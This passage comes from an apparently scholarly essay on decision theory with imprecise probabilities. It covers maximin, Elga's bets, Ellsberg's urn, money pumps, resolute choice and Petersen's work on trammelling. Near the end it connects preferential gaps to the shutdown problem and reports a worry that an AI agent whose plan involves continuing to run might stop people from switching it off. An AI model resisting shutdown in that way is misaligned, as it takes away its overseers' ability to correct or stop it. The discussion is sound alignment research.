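Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2016), in *A Note on Comparative Ambiguity Aversion and Justifiability*, study the same menu with a safe payoff of one third. They raise each payoff to the power 1/θ, so that a higher θ means more risk aversion, and find that the safe act is best under some belief once θ reaches about 1.58. They also prove that, when any belief about the states is allowed, an act that is best under some belief for an expected-utility maximizer remains best under some belief if the agent becomes more risk averse. The risky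 acts are still best under extreme beliefs, though often under a smaller range of beliefs than before. Weinstein (2016), in *The Effect of Changes in Risk Attitude on Strategic Behavior*, independently reached a similar conclusion for games.

So the more freedom the objector has to choose the utility function, the more individual choices a Bayesian can match. But the same utility function must also govern the Bayesian's other choices. A Bayesian with this curve prefers a sure 0.4 to a fair coin toss for 1, while the composite agent, whose utility is linear, prefers the toss.

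Letting the value of money depend on the state is less helpful. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, observes that scaling utility in particular states affects preferences exactly as changing the probabilities does. For instance, a Bayesian who gives H a probability of 0.45 makes the same bets as one who gives it 0.8 but values a dollar about a fifth as much if H is true as if it is false. So if utility may vary in this way, more than one prior can match the agent's choices, which makes it harder to treat a matching prior as the agent's belief. But scaling alone cannot make S best, because it has the same effect as a change of prior and S is not best under any prior.

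Some maximin choices are not optimal under any combination of prior and increasing utility function. Battigalli and colleagues give an example that carries over to S. Suppose we widen the credal set so that the probability of H ranges from 0 to 1, and add an act that pays 0.4 if H is true and 0.7 if it is false. The new act and S both have a worst case of 0.4, so maximin allows either. A Bayesian would choose S over the new act only if certain of H, but would then prefer U to both. The example depends on this tie, and a designer can avoid it by excluding acts that are worse than a rival in some state and better in none. When the probability of H ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, there is no tie, because the new act's worst case is 0.46.

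### The prior behind a maximin choice

When mixtures are available, a maximin choice is also one that a Bayesian with some precise prior could make. For each prior in the credal set, there is a highest expected utility that a Bayesian with that prior could get from the menu. The *least favorable prior* is the one for which this maximum is lowest. With U, D and their mixtures on the menu, a Bayesian who gives H probability p can get the larger of p and 1 − p. This is lowest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.5. The maximin agent tosses a fair coin between U and D, which guarantees an expected payoff of 0.5.

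By the minimax theorem, under suitable conditions, the highest expected utility the agent can guarantee equals the highest available under the least favorable prior in the agent's set. Call this value V. The maximin act has an expected utility of at least V under every prior in the set, including the least favorable one. No act on the menu has an expected utility above V under that prior, so the maximin act is optimal for a precise Bayesian who has it as her prior.

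Hult proves in *Lecture Notes* that a least favorable prior exists when there are finitely many states, losses are bounded below, and the prior can be any probability function. If the set of achievable payoffs also includes its relevant boundary, some choice that minimizes worst-case expected loss is best under that prior. In the urn example, the least favorable prior gives urn 1 a probability of 6/11. The plan that minimizes worst-case expected loss guesses urn 1 after green, urn 2 after red, and urn 1 with probability 9/22 after blue. Its expected loss is about 2.18 whichever urn the ball came from.

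This match is fragile. At p = 0.5, U, D and every mixture of them have the same expected utility, so the Bayesian has no reason to toss the coin and could take U instead. Now let U pay 1.5 instead of 1. The maximin agent takes U with 40% probability, which guarantees an expected utility of 0.6. The Bayesian can match this choice only with a prior of 0.4. At 0.5, U is worth 0.75 and D is worth 0.5, so the Bayesian would take U.

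Raising a single payoff has moved the least favorable prior, though nobody has learned anything about H. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, explain why this happens in general. They define the entropy of a probability function as the lowest expected loss that someone who believes it could achieve with the available acts. Under broad conditions, the least favorable prior is the member of the credal set with the highest entropy, and the worst-case choice minimizes expected loss under that prior. For a forecaster with a logarithmic penalty, entropy is Shannon's measure of uncertainty, but other acts and losses give other measures, so the least favorable prior depends on the decision as well as on the evidence.

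In an example from the Washington notes, a statistician estimates a coin's bias from n tosses, and the loss is the square of the error. The least favorable prior is a beta distribution, a standard family of priors for an unknown proportion, with both parameters equal to half the square root of n. For 4 tosses this is the uniform distribution, under which every bias is equally likely. For 100 tosses both parameters are 5, and the prior concentrates around one half. So the prior a Bayesian would need in order to choose the estimate that minimizes the worst-case expected loss depends on the number of tosses planned, while a person's opinion about the coin should not.

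The maximin agent has separate prices for buying and selling, so it will neither pay $30 for a $100 ticket on H nor issue one for $60. When it is offered the ticket for $30, the least favorable probabilities run from 0.1 to 0.3, and a Bayesian with any of them would also refuse. When it is offered $60 to issue one, the least favorable probabilities run from 0.6 to 0.8. If utility is linear, each refusal matches that of some precise Bayesian, but no single precise Bayesian would make both. Which one the agent matches therefore depends on the menu.

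## Patterns of choice that no single prior explains

The maximin agent's refusals to buy and to issue the ticket on H rule out a single prior only if utility is linear in money, and premise 2 also lets the matching Bayesian have an unusual utility function. A pattern of choices refutes the premise only if no prior can explain it with any utility function that the objector could reasonably propose. Choices about Elga's two bets on H sometimes meet this condition, depending on whether the agent knows that both bets will be offered.

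### Elga's two bets

Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if H is false. Bet B, the bet on H used so far, reverses these payoffs. Anyone who accepts both gains $5 whatever happens, because one bet wins $15 and the other loses $10.

If H has probability p, bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25p, which falls from 12.5 to −5 as p rises from 0.1 to 0.8. This range and B's both include 0, so maximality and E-admissibility permit the agent to accept or decline each bet. With a status-quo tie-breaker, the agent declines both.

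If utility is linear, no prior is consistent with refusing both A and B, because a precise Bayesian declines A only if p is at least 0.6 and B only if p is at most 0.4. Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* includes a proof along these lines that an agent with a precise and unchanging opinion about H never refuses both.

A different utility function can explain why an agent declines each bet when it is offered on its own. Suppose a Bayesian gives H a probability of 0.5 and counts every dollar lost as two. Bets A and B are then each worth 0.5 × 15 − 0.5 × 20 = −2.5, so she declines whichever one she is offered.

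The objector can go further and match the agent's choices on a whole class of bets. With a status-quo tie-breaker, the agent accepts a bet on H only if it is favorable even at p = 0.1, so the possible win must be more than nine times the possible loss. It accepts a bet against H only if the bet is favorable even at p = 0.8, so the win must be more than four times the loss. A Bayesian who gives H a probability of 0.4 and weighs each dollar lost as heavily as six dollars won has the same thresholds. She accepts a bet on H only if the win is more than 6 × 0.6/0.4 = 9 times the loss, and a bet against H only if the win is more than 6 × 0.4/0.6 = 4 times the loss. She therefore agrees with the agent about every such bet offered on its own.

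The imprecise agent and the Bayesians who give losses extra weight disagree about bets with known odds. Suppose a bet pays $15 if a fair coin lands heads and loses $10 if it lands tails. Its expected value is $2.50 under every member of the credal set, so declining is impermissible and the imprecise agent accepts. The Bayesians who count losses twice or six times both decline, because a utility function that makes them cautious about H makes them just as cautious about coins. To make the choices match again, the objector would have to suppose that losing $10 on H is worse than losing $10 on a coin, although the agent cares only about money.

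### When both bets are foreseen

In Elga's own version, the agent knows from the start that someone will offer it A and then B, and that its opinion about H will not change. If it refuses both, it is certain to end up $5 worse off than if it had accepted both.

No precise Bayesian would do this, whatever her prior, so long as her utility increases with her final wealth. If she accepts A, she can secure a gain of $5 by accepting B as well. Accepting A is therefore worth at least as much to her as a sure $5, which is better than gaining nothing. Weighting losses two or six times as heavily as gains makes no difference, because accepting both bets never leads to an overall loss.

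The composite agent may still refuse both bets, depending on its tie-breaker. The status-quo agent, for example, refuses both even when it reasons backwards from the second bet. If it had accepted A, it would have to choose between keeping A alone, worth between −5 and 12.5, and adding B for a sure total of 5. Neither option is better under every member of the set, so it would keep A alone. If it had declined A, it would also decline B. When it is offered A, it is therefore choosing between A alone and nothing, and it declines.

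Foresight does help an agent with a worst-case tie-breaker, as Mahtani (2016) works out for the same interval in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*. After accepting A, the agent would also accept B, because the two bets together guarantee 5, while A alone has a worst case of −5. After declining A, it would decline B, which alone has a worst case of −7.5. So at the start it is choosing between a sure 5 and nothing, and it accepts both bets. It would refuse either bet if that bet were the only one offered.

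In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) withdrew his charge that maximin allows an agent to refuse both bets, and credited Teddy Seidenfeld, Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich with the correction. Chandler proves that a maximin agent accepts at least one of the bets if, among other conditions, the agent is sure that it will choose rationally later and remember its first choice. Under the same conditions, E-admissibility and maximality still permit an agent to refuse both.

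Mahtani objects that this defense of maximin requires the agent to predict its own second choice, which she argues people with imprecise probabilities typically can't do. When the price of a bet falls inside their interval, they decide on a whim, and they could easily have decided the other way with the same evidence and preferences. This seems right about many people, but the composite agent in premise 1 has a fixed tie-breaker and can predict its choice if it knows what that tie-breaker is.

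The objector might try to explain the status-quo agent's refusals by supposing that the Bayesian dislikes betting in itself. If p is 0.5, each bet is worth $2.50, so a dislike worth $3 per bet would lead her to refuse both even when she foresees them. But she would also turn down a free ticket that pays $2 if H is true, since she values it at $1, less than her $3 dislike of betting. The composite agent takes this ticket, which is worth at least 20 cents under every member of the credal set. To match the composite agent's choices, the Bayesian's dislike of betting would have to disappear whenever every member of the set favored a bet, which would build the credal set into her utility function.

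### A cycle of choices

An agent that breaks ties with an outside ranking can have worse problems. Suppose it has three options: Stay, which pays 0; Sure, which pays 1; and Gamble, which is bet B. The designer wants the agent to intervene as little as possible, and ranks the options from least to most intervention as Stay, Gamble, Sure. The agent uses maximality and consults this ranking only when more than one act is permissible.

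| Menu | Permissible | The agent picks |
|---|---|---|
| Stay or Sure | Sure | Sure |
| Stay or Gamble | both | Stay |
| Gamble or Sure | both | Gamble |

Sure pays more than Stay whether or not H is true, so the agent doesn't need the ranking to choose between them. Gamble is worth between −7.5 and 10, a range that includes both 0 and 1, so the agent uses the ranking to choose between Gamble and each of the other options. The agent picks Sure over Stay, Stay over Gamble, and Gamble over Sure.

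A trader could exploit these choices with what philosophers call a money pump. Suppose the agent holds Sure and the trader charges a fee of 0.1 for each exchange. The agent first exchanges Sure for Gamble, because Gamble less the fee is worth between −7.6 and 9.9, a range that still includes 1. It then exchanges Gamble for Stay, and finally Stay for Sure, which is worth the fee under every member of the set. The agent ends up with what it started with, less 0.3, and would make the same trades again. This works only if the agent takes the trades one at a time and the ranking applies to what the agent ends up holding, so that trading does not itself count as intervention.

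Neither a new prior nor a new utility function can rationalize these choices. A precise Bayesian whose utility doesn't depend on the menu gives each option a single expected utility. If she picks Stay over Gamble, she must value Stay at least as much as Gamble, and if she picks Gamble over Sure, she must value Gamble at least as much as Sure. So she must value Stay at least as much as Sure. But Sure pays 1 more than Stay whatever happens, so if her utility increases with money, she must value Sure more than Stay. This contradiction arises for any probability of H and any utility function that increases with money.

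A utility function that changed with the menu could rationalize the cycle, but only in the loose sense in which all behaviour maximizes some utility function.

Other tie-breakers avoid this cycle. A worst-case agent ranks Sure first at 1, then Stay at 0 and Gamble at −7.5. An agent that follows the member of the set that gives H probability 0.45 ranks Gamble first at 1.25, then Sure and Stay. A status-quo agent trades only when every member of the set favors the trade, so no series of trades can return it to its starting point with less money. The outside ranking produces the cycle because it puts Stay above Sure, although every member of the set favors Sure.

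### Choices that depend on the rest of the menu

*Winning isn't enough* (Clifton and DiGiovanni, 2024) suggests that an agent with imprecise probabilities could first find the plans that its beliefs permit and then choose among them by a second criterion, such as maximin expected utility or respect for moral constraints. In a discussion of the paper, one commenter described three options with the same structure as Stay, Sure and Gamble. Stay is worse than Sure under every member of the credal set, and neither can be compared with Gamble. The second criterion ranks Stay highest, then Gamble, then Sure. When all three are available, the agent rules out Stay because Sure is better, but then chooses Gamble over Sure.

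The commenter found this strange for a rational agent and suggested that it violates *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Here, this principle requires that removing an option the agent would not have taken does not change its choice. The agent with the least-intervention ranking violates this principle. It picks Gamble from the full menu, because Sure makes Stay impermissible and Gamble ranks above Sure. If Sure is removed, the agent picks Stay.

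DiGiovanni replied that he and Clifton had been assuming a special case in which everything the second criterion permits is also permissible given the agent's beliefs. He thought it was not obvious what to do outside that case, and he asked which alternative would be less strange.

This restriction would exclude the least-intervention ranking, which puts Stay first even when Sure is available. But it would also make the permissibility rule mostly redundant. If the second criterion only ever selects permissible acts, an agent that followed that criterion alone would make the same choices. The credal set could then affect behaviour only through the second criterion. With maximin it does, because the lowest expected utilities come from the set. Levi (1999) points out in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* that choosing the highest minimum among the maximal acts is equivalent to choosing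 the highest minimum among all acts.

Levi accepts a different kind of menu dependence in his two-stage theory, where the lowest expected utility, or security, can break ties among E-admissible acts. Suppose an agent can either take bet A or decline. Both are E-admissible, and it declines because A has a worst case of −5. Now suppose it can decline or take just one of bets A and B. Whatever the probability of H, at least one of the bets is worth 2.5 or more, so declining is no longer E-admissible. The agent takes A because its worst case is better than B's. Adding B has changed the agent's choice from declining to taking A, even though it does not take B.

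A precise Bayesian who considers A the best of the three must consider it at least as good as declining. She could make these choices only if A and declining were exactly tied, and a small bonus for either would break the tie. Levi sees no mistake in the agent's behaviour because he thinks it cannot compare the options in expected value, so its choices do not reveal an overall ranking that it then fails to follow. An agent that applies maximin to the whole menu would decline in both cases, avoiding the inconsistency, but Levi objects that when both bets are available, this agent picks an option that is not best under any probability.

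### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg described a pattern of choices that many people find sensible. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone will draw one ball at random. You first choose between a ticket that pays $100 if the ball is red and one that pays $100 if it is black. You then choose between a ticket that pays $100 if the ball is red or yellow and one that pays $100 if it is black or yellow. Many people choose red in the first case and black or yellow in the second.

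An agent with a credal set and a worst-case tie-breaker does the same. Every member of its set gives red a probability of one third, but the probability of black ranges from 0 to two thirds:

| Ticket | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Red | $33.33 | $33.33 |
| Black | $0 | $66.67 |
| Red or yellow | $33.33 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $66.67 | $66.67 |

In each choice, both tickets are permissible, and the tie-breaker selects the one with the known odds. *Distinguishing indeterminate belief from "risk-averse" preferences* argues that sets of probabilities can make Ellsberg's choices rationally permissible, but that something else has to explain why a person definitely prefers them. For Levi, the explanation is an innocuous concern for security, which breaks ties between permissible options.

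The objector can't explain these choices by giving the agent a new prior. A Bayesian chooses red over black only if she thinks red at least as likely as black, and she chooses black or yellow over red or yellow only if she thinks black at least as likely as red. She can therefore make both choices only if she thinks red and black equally likely, and she would then be indifferent in both. The composite agent is not indifferent, since it would still choose red if the black ticket came with a free dollar, whereas a Bayesian with equal probabilities would switch to black.

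A new utility function doesn't help either. The tickets pay either $100 or nothing, so the shape of the utility function between those amounts has no effect. Nor can the objector explain the choices by letting the value of $100 depend on the ball's colour. Both tickets in the second choice pay $100 if the ball is yellow, so yellow adds the same amount to the expected utility of each. Without that amount, the second choice is the same as the first. This reasoning relies on Leonard Savage's *sure-thing principle*, the principle that if two acts have the same consequences in some state, those consequences should not affect the choice between them.

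Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, concluded that no probabilities could make such people expected-utility maximizers. He nevertheless considered their behaviour deliberate and orderly, and thought a simple decision rule could describe it. On his account, they act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest, though they do not actually expect the worst. The worst-case tie-breaker is therefore a more extreme version of their caution.

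Unlike the cycle, Ellsberg's pattern need not expose an agent to a money pump. *The Ellsberg paradox and money pumps* presents a way of choosing that produces the pattern but that a money pump cannot exploit. The worst-case agent doesn't trade single tickets in a cycle, because each ticket has one lowest expected value and the agent never pays to exchange a ticket for one with a lower minimum.

Suppose the same draw settles both tickets. Someone who holds one ticket on red and another on black or yellow then receives exactly $100 whatever colour is drawn. A Bayesian who considers red and black equally likely could choose this pair, and if she is risk-averse, she has a reason to prefer it to a pair that might pay $200 or nothing. So a precise Bayesian can match the two choices if they are treated as one plan, as the complete class theorem suggests. But no precise Bayesian has both of the agent's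 definite preferences when the choices are taken separately.

Adding a free dollar to the black ticket removes this match. The black ticket and the red-or-yellow ticket together now pay $101 for certain, while the pair the agent picks still pays $100. As with Elga's bets, the agent's two choices now leave it worse off whatever happens, here by a dollar. A worst-case agent that knows both choices are coming will take the $101, but one that learns of the second choice only after making the first will end up with $100.

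### Levi's defense

According to Levi, a strict Bayesian may be unsure what her probabilities are, but is committed to making every choice as if she had the same ones. A quasi-Bayesian, as Levi calls himself, may recognize several probability functions as permissible and need not use the same one in every decision. Such an agent can justify declining bet A by citing a member of its credal set that gives H a probability of 0.8, and declining bet B by citing another that gives H 0.1. It has not changed its mind between the two bets, because declining A never committed it to the view that H is likely.

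The defense also applies to Ellsberg's urn. Choosing red is best under members that give black a probability below one third, and choosing black or yellow is best under members that give black a probability above one third. Levi (1986), in *The Paradoxes of Allais and Ellsberg*, bases his general theory on the idea that judgements of expected value may fail to put the options in any order. According to Elga, Levi also thought that requiring a person to keep to one probability function would impose "an excessive rigidity" on their judgements over time.

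But Levi's defense also covers every step of the cycle. Stay is better than Gamble if the probability of H is 0.1, Gamble is better than Sure if it is 0.8, and Sure is always better than Stay. Each choice is best under some member of the set, yet the agent loses 0.3 each time it completes the cycle. So defending each choice separately is not enough, because the fault may lie in how the choices fit together.

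Elga makes this kind of complaint about his two bets. He thinks an agent that foresees both bets and refuses both has plainly departed from perfect rationality, though he admits he has no further argument for this.

Chandler doubts that such an intuition is enough to condemn imprecise probabilities. The principle against choosing a dominated option does not apply, Chandler argues, because the agent never faces a single menu that includes refusing both bets. It chooses whether to take A, and later whether to take B. Chandler is right about what the principle covers, but the agent still ends up with $5 less than it could have had, and its designer would want to prevent that whether or not it counts as irrational.

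Levi concedes much of what is in dispute when he answers a similar worry of Walley's. He says that an agent that expects both decisions should consider them together. If it does not expect the second, it has nothing to worry about when it makes the first, and if it is uncertain whether the second will come, it can take that uncertainty into account. For Elga's bets, considering the decisions together means choosing among neither bet, A alone, B alone and both. Taking neither is then impermissible, because taking both is better by 5 under every member of the set.

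This means declining A and declining B can each be permissible when declining both is not. Kalpak, in *Imprecise decision theories for Lockeans*, finds the same structure in rules for deciding what to believe. Under E-admissibility and maximality, an agent may be permitted to believe either of two propositions when it considers them separately, but not to believe both. Kalpak argues that this can be reasonable, for instance if the agent is sure that the two are unlikely to be true together.

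Levi and Elga therefore still disagree mainly about agents that foresee both bets but must decide on them one at a time and cannot bind themselves to a plan. Such an agent needs a further rule to connect its choices.

Fitting no single prior is not in itself a merit, even if Levi is right that a rational agent may fit none. Ellsberg's chooser fits none because it treats known and unknown odds differently, which a designer might well want. But the agent with the least-intervention ranking does so because it will pay to go through a cycle of choices that leaves it where it started. If that agent managed a budget, its owners would be better off with almost any precise Bayesian who shared their aims.

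## Planning ahead and the completion of preferences

An agent that foresees a series of offers can avoid many sure losses by choosing a plan for the whole series instead of judging each offer on its own. But an agent that keeps to such a plan may act as if it had lost its preferential gaps, which would help the objector, since a precise Bayesian has none. This is called *trammelling*. People who hope to use preferential gaps to make AI agents accept shutdown disagree about how extensive trammelling is.

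### Three ways to handle a series of choices

The usual test case is the *single-souring money pump*, which involves an option A, a slightly worse option A−, and an option B that the agent cannot rank against either. In the earlier cycle, Sure (which pays 1) is A, Stay (which pays 0) is A−, and Gamble (the bet on H) is B. Keeping the names Sure, Stay and Gamble avoids confusion with Elga's bets A and B.

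The agent starts with Sure and can swap it for Gamble. If it does, it can then swap Gamble for Stay. Maximality permits each swap on its own, but an agent that makes both swaps ends up with 1 less than it started with, whether or not H is true.

Decision theorists distinguish three approaches to such a series of choices. A *myopic* agent considers each choice in isolation. A *sophisticated* agent reasons backwards from the last step, predicting what it would do there and making its earlier choices in light of that prediction. A *resolute* agent chooses a plan at the start and carries it out, even if it might have chosen differently at a step it faced alone.

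If an agent's preferences have gaps, they do not determine what it does in a series of choices. In the discussion of *What's hard about the shutdown problem*, Thornley points out that maximality can apply to single choices or to whole plans. If it applies only to single choices, the agent can end up with Stay. If it applies to plans, the agent chooses among all three outcomes at once, and maximality excludes Stay because Sure is better.

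The tie-breaker also matters. The table shows where the agent with the least-intervention ranking (Stay, then Gamble, then Sure) ends up in this series and in another that runs the opposite way, from Stay to Gamble to Sure.

| The agent is | Sure, then Gamble, then Stay | Stay, then Gamble, then Sure |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | ends with Stay | ends with Stay |
| Sophisticated | ends with Sure | ends with Stay |
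| Resolute | ends with Gamble | ends with Gamble |

When it starts with Sure, the sophisticated agent keeps it, because it foresees that it would later swap Gamble for Stay. When it starts with Stay, it foresees that it would keep Gamble and never reach Sure, so it compares Stay with Gamble and keeps Stay, although it could have gained 1 for certain. Only the resolute agent avoids Stay in both series. Thornley concludes that agents with incomplete preferences have to be resolute to escape money pumps. An agent with a worst-case tie-breaker can avoid Stay in these two series without being resolute. It ranks Sure above Stay and Stay above Gamble, so by planning ahead it ends up with Sure both times.

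Because the agent is resolute, it refuses to swap Gamble for Stay after giving up Sure for Gamble, even though it would have picked Stay if Stay and Gamble had been its only options from the start.

### Elga's three repairs

Elga looks for a rule that makes it irrational to refuse both of his bets but leaves each bet optional when it is offered alone. He considers three proposals and rejects them all.

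One proposal is that acting narrows the agent's beliefs. An agent that declines bet A discards every probability under which declining was a mistake. Since A is worth declining only if H is at least 60% likely, the agent's probability interval for H shrinks from 0.1–0.8 to 0.6–0.8. Bet B is then worth between 5 and 10, so the agent has to accept it.

Elga objects that this changes beliefs without evidence. Suppose someone's beliefs about rain make it reasonable to wear either an uncomfortable rain poncho or a suede jacket that isn't waterproof. On the narrowing proposal, putting on the poncho would make them confident of rain, and putting on the jacket would make them confident of dry weather, even though they have learned only what they are wearing.

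Accepting narrowing would also mean conceding most of premise 2. An agent that refused to pay $45 for a $100 ticket on H would keep only the interval from 0.1 to 0.45. If it then paid $30 for such a ticket, it would keep only 0.3 to 0.45. After enough choices of this kind, it would be very close to a precise Bayesian.

Another proposal leaves the agent's beliefs alone and has it form a plan whenever it acts. If it declines bet A, it plans to accept bet B, and then does so. Elga's counterexample is Sally, who cares only about money and has very imprecise beliefs about rain. In one situation she declines A and is then offered B, and in another she is offered only B. The planning rule forbids her to decline B in the first situation but not in the second. Because her beliefs and the monetary consequences of accepting or declining B are the same in both, Elga infers that rationality cannot require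 different things of her.

Declining B after A would break Sally's plan, but Elga doubts that this counts against declining. He argues that if she minds breaking plans, she doesn't care only about money, and if she doesn't mind, it is unclear why the plan should matter. He thinks a bare rule against breaking plans is about as plausible as a bare rule against breaking mirrors.

On the last proposal, declining A and declining B are each rational, but the sequence of declining both is not. Elga thinks it fails for the same reason as the planning rule. If perfect rationality requires avoiding irrational sequences, Sally may decline B only if she has not already declined A, so this proposal too treats her two situations differently.

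Defenders of resolute choice reject the assumption behind the Sally example, because people who keep to their plans sometimes satisfy their desires better than people who reconsider. Elga acknowledges this literature in a note but is not persuaded. Gustafsson (2022) devotes a chapter of *Money-Pump Arguments* to the case against resolute choice.

A designer can largely set this dispute aside, because storing the plan in the agent's memory and having the agent follow it prevents a sure loss of $5, whether or not rationality requires the agent to follow it. The difference between Sally's two situations also counts against premise 2. Suppose she declines B when it is offered alone but accepts it after declining A. Declining A leaves her wealth unchanged, so a precise Bayesian who cares only about final wealth could make both choices only if she were indifferent between accepting and declining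 B. But an indifferent Bayesian who foresaw both bets would have accepted A, since A and B together guarantee $5.

### Replies from Moss and Chandler

Moss requires people to identify with one precise probability when they decide. As Lennertz explains, this is stricter than letting them act at any moment on any probability in their interval. Someone who declines bet A while identifying with 0.8 would have to switch to identifying with a probability of 0.4 or less moments later to decline bet B.

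Moss thinks people usually can't change so quickly or so easily, which is why refusing both bets would normally be irrational. This explanation appeals to psychology rather than to the profit that the two bets together guarantee. If the offers come a night apart, as in the bus ticket case, she thinks someone can rationally refuse both, even if they knew all along that both were coming. She compares them to a person in a moral dilemma, who can rationally act one way on one occasion and another way on the next.

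An agent that always identified with the same member of its credal set would choose as a precise Bayesian does, like any agent with a fixed-member tie-breaker. Moss's agent can switch members, so it is more like a succession of precise Bayesians, and it can lose money when it switches. Software may lack people's reluctance to switch, so a designer who followed Moss's account would have to decide how often the agent could do so. The less often it could switch, the more it would choose like a single precise Bayesian.

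Chandler proves that a maximin agent with foresight accepts at least one bet, whatever its probability interval for H. If the lowest probability in the interval is above 0.4, bet B has a positive worst case, so the agent would accept B after declining A. If the lowest probability is 0.4 or less, declining A has a worst case of at most 0. Accepting A has a worst case of at least 5, because the agent will then either accept B too, for a sure gain of 5, or keep A alone, which it does only if A's worst case is at least 5. So the agent accepts A.

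Besides the conditions mentioned earlier, the proof requires the agent to know its own credal set and to be sure its opinion about H won't change. Chandler argues that Elga gives no reason to prefer his principle to a slightly weaker one that includes these conditions. Chandler also denies that rationality requires an agent to be able to bind itself to a plan, since rationality doesn't determine which options an agent gets. This is a good defense of maximin, but it doesn't help an agent with preferential gaps.

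### Dynamic Strong Maximality

For agents that do have gaps, Sami Petersen proposes a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). Petersen wants to show that such agents can avoid *dominated* plans, meaning plans that are worse than another available plan by the agent's own standards. The rule adapts Strong Maximality, a rule for single choices from Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. At each point, the agent goes through these steps:

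1. It lists the plans that are still available.
2. It eliminates every plan that is worse than another on the list. It then eliminates any plan that it considers exactly as good as one it has already eliminated, and repeats this until no more plans drop out.
3. It looks back at its earlier choices. If a remaining plan was unacceptable at an earlier point, and another remaining plan was acceptable then, it drops the plan that was unacceptable.
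4. It picks any plan that is left.

In the single-souring money pump, Stay is unacceptable at the start because Sure is better, so the agent may aim for Sure or Gamble. If it swaps Sure for Gamble, it can then keep Gamble or take Stay. Neither is better, so both survive step 2. But Stay was unacceptable at the start and Gamble was not, so step 3 eliminates Stay. Petersen emphasizes that the agent never acts against its preferences, because it has no preference between Gamble and Stay.

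The rule also prevents the agent from declining both of Elga's bets. Taking neither bet is unacceptable at the start because taking both is better by 5. If the agent declines A, it can still take B alone or take neither. Step 3 eliminates taking neither, so the agent accepts B. Dynamic Strong Maximality is therefore a precise version of the planning proposal, and Elga could raise the Sally objection against it too.

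Petersen proves that the rule gives an agent two kinds of protection. An agent is *unexploitable* if its preferences never force it into a sure loss. It is *opportunistic* if it also never takes a sure loss, or passes up a sure gain, when its preferences allow but don't force it to. When there are no chance events, even a myopic agent that uses Strong Maximality is unexploitable if its preferences are *Suzumura consistent*, which means that they contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. Preferences derived from a credal set satisfy this condition. The earlier cycle of Stay, Gamble and Sure came from the tie-breaker.

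Opportunism requires looking ahead. Petersen shows that when there are no chance events, a plan acceptable under the rule stays acceptable as the agent carries it out, and any plan the agent finds acceptable later was acceptable earlier. The agent therefore never ends up with an outcome that was dominated at the start. The same holds when there are chance events, as long as the agent keeps reconsidering its plans and the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.

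An agent that reasons backwards doesn't need this last condition, but it can't predict a later choice between incomparable options. The standard remedy is to solve the whole problem once for each option it might choose and then compare the solutions. Petersen proves that this remedy can fail with Strong Maximality alone but succeeds with the dynamic version.

The proofs assume that the agent's preferences stay the same and that its beliefs are precise, so the gaps in its preferences come from its values. The proofs carry over to bets on H if no evidence about H arrives between choices. Each member of the credal set then gives one fixed way of valuing the final outcomes, just as each of several utility functions would.

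### How far trammelling can go

Petersen calls an agent trammelled if repeated choice shrinks its set of permissible options. Petersen and Eric Chen argue that this does not happen when the agent knows in advance which choices are coming. They imagine a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking, anyone can predict where it will stop, but it was free to pick either at the start and still has no preference between them. Petersen acknowledges that this is a conceptual argument and not a theorem.

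The theorems deal with cases where a series of choices seems to have ended but a further choice unexpectedly appears. If that choice adds no new outcomes, there is no trammelling. For example, an agent that has picked Gamble over Sure and then discovers that it can swap back may still keep Gamble or switch to Sure.

New outcomes can cause trammelling. Suppose the agent has picked Gamble over Sure when an unexpected offer of Stay arrives. To remain opportunistic, it has to consider its earlier and later choices together, and Stay is worse than Sure, which it gave up. It will therefore always keep Gamble, even though it doesn't prefer Gamble to Stay.

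Petersen also proves a limit on this kind of trammelling. If all outcomes can be sorted into classes so that the agent can compare any two outcomes in the same class, but no two from different classes, then the choice between the best outcomes of the different classes remains open however many choices the agent faces. Here one class contains Sure and Stay and the other contains only Gamble, so the choice between Sure and Gamble remains open. The number of mutually incomparable options therefore limits how complete the agent's preferences can become.

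This limit assumes that comparability is transitive, so that an agent that can compare x with y and y with z can also compare x with z. That is reasonable for an agent that never compares outcomes of different kinds, however good or bad they are. But when incomparability comes from a credal set, a large enough difference in value makes two options comparable. The agent can compare Gamble with a sure 11, which is better under every member of the set, and a sure 11 with a sure 1, but it can't compare Gamble with a sure 1. If payments that large are possible, the outcomes don't sort into separate classes.

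Another of Petersen's results assumes only that preferences are transitive. Under that assumption, the choice between incomparable outcomes remains open if no outcome anywhere in the agent's preferences is better than any of them. This result is of little use for outcomes involving money, because a larger sum is always better.

Without these guarantees, a gap can shrink a lot. Suppose the agent turns down a sure 9 to keep Gamble. If it then gets an unexpected smaller offer, it has to refuse, since it could have had 9. Before, it could accept or refuse any sum between −7.5 and 10 in exchange for Gamble, but now it can do so only between 9 and 10. In such swaps it acts as if H were at least 76% likely, the probability at which Gamble is worth 9. This is much like Elga's narrowing, except that the agent's beliefs have not changed.

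### Has the agent completed its preferences?

John Wentworth, who wrote *Why Not Subagents?* with David Lorell, thinks Petersen defines trammelling wrongly. In his view, the agent somehow picks one of the permissible plans at the start and from then on behaves as if it had complete preferences in favour of that plan, so all the trammelling happens at the first step. Wentworth thinks it doesn't matter that other plans were also permissible, because safety depends on what the agent does. An agent whose plan involves continuing to run might stop people from switching it off.

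Petersen replies that treating the plan as a sign of complete preferences leads to false predictions. Suppose the agent picks Gamble from a menu of Sure, Gamble and Stay. It might pick Sure if it faced the same menu again, so it doesn't prefer Gamble to Sure. It isn't indifferent between them either. If it were, it would always choose Gamble once Gamble paid 1 more, but it might still choose Sure.

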